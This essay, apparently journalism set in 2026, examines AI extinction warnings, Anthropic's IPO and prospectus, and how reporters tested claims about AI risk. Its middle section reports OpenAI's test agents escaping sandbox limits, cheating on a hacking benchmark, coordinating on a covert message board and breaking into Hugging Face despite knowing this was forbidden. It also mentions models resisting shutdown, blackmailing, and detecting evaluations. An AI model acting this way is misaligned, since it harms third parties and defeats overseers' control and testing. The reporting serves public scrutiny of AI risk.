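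Participants also already knew something about deepfakes, biased software and lost jobs, and five headlines about extinction would not make them forget. The distraction argument is about a slower effect, in which the press neglects these subjects for months and people gradually stop thinking about them. This would be an example of what communication researchers call agenda-setting, in which the subjects the media cover most come to seem the most important. The control group saw nothing, so comparing it with the existential group measures the effect of extinction stories on their own. In a newspaper, though, an extinction story may take the place of one about surveillance, and readers then lose what they would have learned from the surveillance story.

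Another problem is that ratings don't require people to choose between risks. A person can give both extinction and biased software eight out of ten, then give all her spare time to a campaign against one of them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, sign a petition or give their views on policy, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same, on average, as that of immediate ones, which is strange if they understood "existential" to mean the end of humanity.

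The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people care less about other harms, but much weaker evidence about whether months of coverage would.

### Editors and legislators

The original argument was mostly about people who can decide what gets attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against individuals being distracted, but says it leaves open what happens to "institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise, and regulatory attention". The review contrasts the finding with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms harder to see.

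Legislators are a more plausible case for crowding out than newspapers. A website can publish six times as many stories about AI as it did last year, but if a parliamentary committee with twelve days for hearings spends eight on superintelligence, it has only four left for subjects such as police use of facial recognition. In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", whose guests included Max Tegmark. The panel took time that Sanders could have spent with warehouse workers, but he might not have spent it with them anyway, and a senator who becomes alarmed about extinction may take more interest in AI generally.

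Narayanan thinks the second possibility has been more common. He says fears of distraction have not come true, either for individual opinions or for the coalitions that try to influence policy. Since President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, he says, the AI-safety and AI-ethics camps have benefited from each other many times, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is an informed observer's judgment rather than a count of laws or hearings, but it carries some weight because he used to believe the opposite.

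According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The Lords also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Their warning shows that the argument about distraction had reached Parliament, but it is not evidence that anyone had been distracted.

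Subjects other than extinction might also push present harms aside. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* describes a CNN interview in which Gebru blamed talk of both geopolitical rivalry and future autonomous machines for drawing attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. In November 2026, American senators warned that AI might outpace the country's ability to protect its banks, hospitals and power grid. A committee may ignore biased hiring software because it is thinking about China or hackers, and researchers who measured only its interest in extinction would misidentify the cause.

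The opposite complaint, that present harms distract from extinction, is no better tested. The LessWrong post argues that in Washington the unpopularity of AI ethics has damaged the word "safety" and made it harder to get a hearing on extinction. A commenter there pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi had not shown that worry about immediate harms doesn't reduce worry about extinction. The commenter feared that people who focus on immediate problems would draw money and talent away from work on catastrophe. Gebru and Bender have nearly the same fear about people who focus on extinction.

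Hearing transcripts and witness lists are public, so researchers could compare how much time legislators gave to extinction, national security and present harms, and which experts they invited, before and after September 2026. Newsrooms would be harder to study because only the editor knows which stories about data centres or border surveillance she turned down, and whether Coxon had anything to do with the decision.

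## What the people who warn gain and lose

Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the price of its November 2026 share sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A warning that moved the share price by 1% would change the value of that stake by about $1.5 billion. With so much money involved, people who warn out of fear should behave differently from people who warn to sell something, and outsiders should be able to see some of the difference.

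### What each reading predicts

| Question | If the speakers are sincerely alarmed | If the purpose is to sell |
|---|---|---|
| When do the warnings appear? | After accidents or alarming results, and before there is anything to sell | Around product launches and fundraising |
| Who gives them? | Staff who work with the models, and outsiders with no shares | Mainly executives, with employees keeping to an approved message |
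| What do they cost the speaker? | Sometimes money, a job or a product | Little or nothing |
| What happens as a share sale nears? | No change, or more warnings if the technology looks worse | The warnings get louder and stress how powerful the product is |

Serazio makes a claim about the warnings' effect, not their motive, so evidence about customers and investors could count against it, but not evidence about how the people who warn behave. The view that the warnings are sincere is also hard to disprove from behavior. Frightened people with families and shares often keep quiet, so an employee's silence doesn't prove that he is calm.

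### Before there was anything to sell

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer for LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. DeepMind was then about a year old and had no products. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few days later he called on governments to regulate it.

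By July 2023, when Vox published *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic's founders were giving safety as their reason for leaving OpenAI. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic that summer and found dread everywhere. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Roose compared himself to a food writer visiting a kitchen where his hosts would talk only about food poisoning.

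In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of disaster at 25%, as Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported only in December that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for a possible listing. People at Anthropic have talked about catastrophe so often that a share sale in almost any month would have followed some recent warning. Jacob Coxon's resignation ten weeks before this sale is therefore poor evidence that the timing was planned.

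But a laboratory without a product still needs investors and a small number of very sought-after researchers, and a mission to prevent disaster can attract both. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The early statements show that nobody invented the fear for the share sale, but the founders may still have known it was useful. By November 2025 some people in Silicon Valley were accusing Amodei of overhyping the risks to help his business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He answered that people could already verify some of what he said, and that the rest would depend on the future.

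### Resigning, refusing and staying

Coxon told Axios that he could not profit if his post raised Anthropic's value. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) reported that he had left the company before his shares vested (became his to keep). This removes an obvious motive, but only in relation to Anthropic, and he had worked at OpenAI from 2023.

Coxon's loss of his shares is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks, because he would have lost them by leaving even if he had said nothing. By speaking out, he risked future jobs at AI companies. He was considering work as an independent commentator or for an auditing agency, and Gizmodo expressed little doubt that he had more choices after that week than before it.

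Daniel Kokotajlo's case is clearer because he risked money to remain free to criticise OpenAI. When he left in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Someone who thought the danger was just marketing would have had a strong financial reason to sign.

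Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic, so they made no comparable sacrifice. But their timing was odd for a sales campaign. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* calls it unusual, "to say the least", for people inside a firm to air doomsday warnings about its most advanced products, and even more so while the firm is courting investors.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that no underwriter (a bank that sells the shares) would want headlines saying a client has no plan for its worst problem. It took the absence of a corporate reply from Anthropic as a sign that events had overtaken the company. This is weak evidence, because a company that had staged the warning would probably have stayed quiet too. Hubinger's statement is better evidence. An employee promoting the next model might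 call it dangerously powerful, but he would have no commercial reason to add that his employer doesn't know how to control it.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused the training of new models after its agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies, but had resumed by mid-September, according to Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). At the end of September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributed the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. Holding back a finished model is expensive, particularly a week after a rival has launched one. But a model that does badly in safety tests may also be a bad product, and a company that doesn't fear human extinction might still hold it back to avoid lawsuits.

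Altman made his other, smaller sacrifice on 12 September, when he said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, and Hindustan Times took his remark as a dig at Anthropic. He also kept raising money. In October, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers.

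In 2023 Anthropic promised never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safeguards. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Memorandum, a newsletter, says that under the replacement policy Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and also faced a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would therefore not have to pause if it had fallen behind its rivals, however dangerous its own model looked. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could make Anthropic delay a training run, describes the old policy as a restraint from which Anthropic released itself. Anthropic was still privately owned when it made the change, so pressure from public shareholders cannot explain it.

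Ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that the call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, not current ones. This is consistent with Amodei's essay, which did not ask anyone to stop releasing models. It also suited Anthropic's business, since the company told investors in its prospectus that new models drive revenue and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a sample week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development.

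Anthropic has lost business over a principle at least once. It fell out with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. This shows some willingness to give up money, but the dispute was about how militaries may use AI, not about the risk of extinction.

The loss of the pledge matters most to anyone who uses Anthropic's warnings to predict how it will behave. It is weaker evidence about whether the warnings are sincere, since a company that thinks its rivals are reckless would also refuse to stop alone. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Anthropic once promised to "sound the alarm" or push for a pause if the evidence turned bad, but never made clear how it would decide to halt. Amodei's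 September essay arguably sounded the alarm. The decision to halt still rests with the founders, who jointly control a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Other shareholders can't force them to keep or break Amodei's listing-day promise to take as long as safety requires.

### The prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. Reuters saw a version in late September, and Anthropic published one on 26 October. Both contained the warning about "catastrophic or existential risks".

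Few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their product could lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. After the draft leaked, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which had invested in Anthropic, told CNBC that "people are just reacting to a draft". The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* interpreted his comment as an attempt to play down the warnings. An investor who expected fear to raise the share price would have had little reason to play them down.

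The Los Angeles Times quotes the central passage, which says that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if not developed and deployed responsibly". The condition at the end makes the danger sound like a reason to buy from a responsible developer. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only in the passive voice, and this passage doesn't name who would develop the AI. Anthropic did admit that its efforts to reduce the risks might fail. It was more specific about its own models, which it said might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. It also admitted that a model may detect when someone is testing it, which limits how well the company can judge the model's safety.

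Lawyers have at least as much influence over such wording as marketers. When something goes wrong at a listed company and its shares fall, shareholders often sue, claiming they didn't know about the risk. Levine (2026) writes in *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus* that the company's usual defence is "You did know about the bad thing", because it was on page 73, but that this does not often work. John Coffee, who teaches securities law at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that once the SEC has signed off on Anthropic's disclosures, they will limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A company would therefore have a reason to mention catastrophe even if it privately thought extinction absurd.

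Product liability gives Anthropic a reason to say less about the dangers of AI. Someone harmed by a model could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. CBS News quotes Anthropic's admission that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

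Anthropic's lawyers had to disclose risks to shareholders without making admissions that people harmed later could use against the company. State of AI predicted in early September that they would describe the risk of extinction as a risk of regulation, reputational damage and lawsuits, and they largely did. In a passage quoted by Mint, Anthropic says that models developing too quickly to be made safe could make "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. The prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because the company had legal reasons both to mention the danger and to keep it vague.

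The prospectus is better evidence of what they thought fear would do to the business. Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that it would describe public hostility to AI as a key risk, and the published version warned that a safety incident could provoke a backlash and stricter rules. Risk sections list only ways to lose money, so nobody would expect this one to mention new customers attracted by the warnings. But Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that businesses are attracted to models they can control and understand. That is an argument for selling safety, and a warning that the next model may escape would reassure few customers.

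### The first day's trading

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, rose as high as $115 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the company's closing value at about $1.75 trillion, including shares that staff and others had yet to receive.

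The 17% first-day rise in Anthropic's shares was ordinary, so it is weak evidence for a critic who says that the company's warnings of apocalypse attracted investors. In Jay Ritter's long-run figures, the average first-day rise for American listings is a little under 20%, largely because banks tend to set the price low enough to be sure of selling every share. Anthropic's shares were also scarce. The offering covered less than 6% of the company, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that about half of the institutions that applied got none.

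Anthropic's revenue explains its high valuation, even if fear of AI added nothing. Its annualised revenue was $1.4 billion in March 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and investors then valued it at $61 billion, or about 44 times as much. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reported revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a rate of $68 billion a year, and the closing price valued the company at about 26 times that. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of revenue after the warnings of 2026 than before them. Such ratios usually fall as a company grows, so the drop doesn't prove that the warnings did any harm.

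The estimates before the sale support the same conclusion. The day after Coxon resigned, State of AI reported that bankers had discussed a value of up to $2 trillion. In early October, after a month of news coverage about extinction, prospective buyers still put it at up to $2 trillion. According to The Paypers, they cut this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and cut it again when technology shares fell in November. The buyers may also have considered the warnings, but the large changes followed financial news.

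A share price can also fail to reflect investors' fear of extinction, because money in the bank would be as useless to a dead investor as shares. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if humanity survives, and there is a 10% chance that it won't. Unless she would rather spend the money now, an investor should compare the share with cash as if there were no danger, rather than taking 10% off the share's value, because she can use either one only if she lives. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) makes the same point and calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

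Shares in other AI companies moved the opposite way in September. On the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11%. These falls are no more conclusive. One analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) asked who would pay for all the data centres if the race slowed, which is a worry about chip orders rather than about dying. A slowdown that hurts Nvidia might help a laboratory that already has a good model.

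To measure a warning's effect on Anthropic, someone would have to compare the change in its share price from just before the warning to just after with the change at similar companies, on a day with no other important news. Nobody could do this in September because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading.

### Who would gain from new rules

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control it. "And if they can do that, they can prevent competition," he said. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that hurt start-ups.

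The companies' positions on actual proposals give a way of checking this.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Required safety testing of models costing over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | Stopped states from regulating AI | Opposed it | Wanted federal rules to override state ones |
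| California's SB 53 (2025, passed) | Made large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Endorsed it | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |

Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with $50 million is exempt from them, so the law can't protect Anthropic by burdening start-ups with paperwork. It could still be a greater burden for a challenger with $600 million in revenue than for a company with a hundred times as much. The table also counts against a shared plot to win regulation through fear, since OpenAI resisted both Californian bills after Altman had signed the extinction statement. Altman's record fits the suspicion that some executives prefer rules for a distant danger to rules that apply to them now.

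Amodei's September proposals deserve more suspicion than SB 53. His speed limits for competing laboratories would need a government waiver from competition law, which exists in large part to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. According to Hindustan Times, none of his proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic commercially, because its current models are more than capable enough for most business customers. A pause might even benefit Anthropic if the makers of cheaper open models had to slow down too. But someone who sincerely wanted an industry-wide slowdown would need the same waiver.

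Sacks replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought a slowdown was important, they should slow down themselves. Anthropic did accept outside evaluators on its own, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone. It is fair to challenge a company that asks for sacrifices in this way, but Sacks ignores the usual answer that less careful competitors would pull ahead. Anthropic does not welcome every restriction, and in June it sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its own models, according to Fortune. It may have been seeking favourable rules, or it may simply have thought the control was bad policy.

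### Telling the readings apart

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan, and the change in Anthropic's own language are all much easier to explain if the speakers were sincere. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of disaster at 25%. The prospectus said that AI "could" pose existential risks. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic discusses the risks "not because we think they are inevitable, but because we think they are avoidable", according to Anews. The company's official statements became more reassuring as the sale approached, while its employees' statements became more alarming. The opposite would be more likely if the warnings were a planned sales campaign.

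The founders' billions, the support for SB 53, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the first day's rise are consistent with the warnings being either sincere or hype. The abandoned pledge and the release of Opus 5.5 show commercial pressure outweighing caution, which could happen just as easily to people whose fear is real.

The timing of future warnings will be a better test of whether they are a sales pitch. The National reports that Anthropic insiders will be allowed to sell their shares in stages around the company's first earnings reports, and that PitchBook, a financial data company, expects 2027 to be the stock's weakest year. It would be real evidence of a sales pitch if executives talked up Claude's terrifying power in the weeks before each release of shares and went quiet afterwards, and evidence against it if the warnings continued to follow accidents and test results.

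## What evidence reporters had and how they tested it

Reporters could already check some of the claims they were printing. A typical story that autumn said that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, that AI was speeding up its own development, and that it might kill everyone within ten years. The break-in is an incident, so a reporter can compare what the people involved say with the records. The speed of development is a trend, and any figure for it depends on what somebody measured and what they compared it with. The chance of extinction is a forecast, and until its deadline passes a reporter can only examine the reasons given for it. A story that doesn't distinguish between these claims makes the forecast seem more credible because the break-in really happened.

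### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 puzzles in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

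On 26 August reporters received a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI summarised its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI-safety groups, wrote the outside analysis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

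The two accounts agree on the main facts. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, some of the puzzles had no known solution, and agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. There were 198 puzzles that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the puzzles discussed on the message board.

The accounts differ over what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI stresses that they were looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had already obtained their flags in a forbidden way and expected the scorer to catch them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags, so they gained nothing by breaking in.

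The new evidence also changed the story the press had told in July. Fortune had run the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which was reasonable given what people knew at the time. In August, OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning that the models write out as they work. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and called this "arguably unauthorized". Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents active on the board during the main attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the activity was out of bounds; at least one agent refused.

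Reporters at the Guardian still thought much of the coverage was misleading. In September they answered readers' questions in a session that Formosa Deportiva reposted. One of them said the swarm of agents "was doing what it was being told to do", which was to pass a test. She said her sources warned against attributing intentions to AI, and that doing so helped an industry that seemed to want favourable regulation. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, had made a similar point to Live Science in July, in an interview that Häggström discusses in *Going rogue*. Buckley blamed any failure on the people who designed a test that rewarded reaching the objective and then relaxed the security around it.

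The objection is right that the agents pursued the goal they were given, but they did not follow their instructions. They were allowed only one way of breaking into each piece of software and were told that any other way would count as failure. Similarly, a salesman who bribes somebody to win a contract, after his manager told him not to, is pursuing the goal he was given but disobeying his manager.

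"Told" may be accurate in some cases, but the order came from another agent. Agents on the board received requests and assignments from one another, and Wijk and colleagues think some may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Some coverage erred in the opposite direction. The PBS headline *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* is wrong, because people chose a hacking test, weakened the safeguards, set impossible tasks and left the agents running for days. OpenAI's phrase, "dangerous actions that no human directed", is accurate, since nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Fortune in August, thought that phrases like "going rogue" made AI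 harder to control. The article argued that the people who build agents seem less responsible if the public believes the agents act on their own. Seth's example was Anthropic's break-ins rather than OpenAI's.

One of the more useful stories, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the board was. They rebuilt the software the agents had been using, which unintentionally wiped the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

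The Guardian's objection weakens the extinction warnings less than it seems to, because Bostrom's paperclip machine also does what it is told and can be dangerous without malice. Geoffrey Hinton takes the break-in very seriously but does not think the agents have feelings. He told the Guardian that they were copying human language when they wrote "Oh my God", according to Ajker Patrika, which relayed the interview in Bengali. Reporters can report that the agents broke explicit rules without settling whether they "wanted" anything.

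The incident's implications for future systems are a matter of interpretation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI, a strong claim to make six weeks after the event. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it "might be the last one we get". She published the essay separately from the investigation and marked it as her own opinion, so a newspaper that quotes the line as a finding of the investigation misrepresents it.

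The investigation had limits that few short news stories have room to explain. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period, agreed on the seven questions they would answer, and could redact what they wrote. They did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had far too many logs to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

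A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Scientific American quoted an expert who also asked for enough detail for other scientists to see what had happened. The main facts still seem reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing security failure, and Hugging Face had reported the attack before either company had identified the culprit.

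### How fast the models are improving

Before November 2026, most of what outsiders knew about the pace of work inside Anthropic came from the company itself. METR's report of 5 November was an outside check, though Anthropic supplied the data. METR examined the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

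METR estimated overall that models were improving about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A model that used to gain ten points a year on a test would now gain about 20, but the gain could be as low as 13 or as high as 30. A gain of 13 would hardly be news, while 30 would alarm people who had never worried about AI before. A headline saying "twice as fast" is accurate but leaves out that range.

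METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called this percentage very uncertain too.

There are other reasons to treat the estimate with caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, and models may be improving less at messy work that is hard to define, as Chan and Huamani explained for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later one look better. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

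Outsiders cannot check most of this, so they have to trust METR. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

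Two details count against the suspicion that this was hype. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company trying to make its models sound frighteningly powerful would have overstated it. METR's staff also had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they do not seem to have been looking for it.

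Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. For example, suppose AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and has no effect on the other 45%. A project that used to take 100 days would then take about 50, with 5 days for the first part and 45 for the second, so the company would be only about twice as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 45 days.

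One common doubt about recursive self-improvement is that the slowest part of research sets the pace of the whole. Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models, expects this kind of friction to keep AI from improving itself at a runaway pace. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that a language model learns to program from code people have written, so it is not obvious where it would learn to write better code than any person could.

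The reply to Lambert is that the 45% may shrink. If AI did 90% of the work at the same speed, the project would take under 18 days. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. The reply to Newport is that companies also train models by trial and error, rewarding whatever works, so the models are not confined to imitation. But trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's index consists of such tasks, so it is a poor guide to whether models are also getting better at choosing research questions. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant.

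By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his central estimate to around 2030, and critics could reasonably say that the "AI 2027" scenario was running late. A year later, Mowshowitz interpreted METR's findings as putting AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. He wrote that on a "naive extrapolation" full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, and that if it came that quickly it would probably kill everyone. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong and that obstacles might appear. METR had measured only the speed-up, from which Mowshowitz extrapolated the date, and the prediction about deaths was his own.

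### What "greater than 10 percent" rests on

Evan Hubinger presented his figure as a personal estimate, not a measurement. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* quoted him accurately: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". It also told readers that the number was not Anthropic's. His reasons explain why he is worried, but not how he arrived at the 10% figure.

To estimate the risk, a researcher has to put a probability on each step. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that its goals are hostile to human survival, and a 40% chance that it then kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. A colleague who chooses 30%, 30% and 20% gets just under 2%, while one who chooses 70%, 70% and 60% gets 29%. All three might have read the same papers, and no existing evidence shows which of them is right.

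Reporters who wanted firmer evidence often turned to surveys of experts. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had specialists and "superforecasters" estimate various risks and then argue with one another for months.

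| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2023) | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| AI researchers (2023) | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

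The two answers from the AI researchers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts put the questions to different groups, so no individual respondent gave contradictory answers. But if a change of wording can double the answer, the answers are too imprecise to use in much calculation.

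None of these figures confirms Hubinger's. The AI Impacts questions in the table had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are left powerless, whereas he was talking about everyone dying within ten years. Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The 0.38% that the Irish Times quoted came from 89 superforecasters. Specialists in the same tournament gave a figure about eight times as high, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

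In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared forecasts of human extinction from AI with other risk estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they understand the physics and can track asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction from AI has no past cases and no agreed theory, so forecasters have only their judgment. In their view, a good record on elections or wars does not show that a forecaster can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance, and no record could show it within a useful time.

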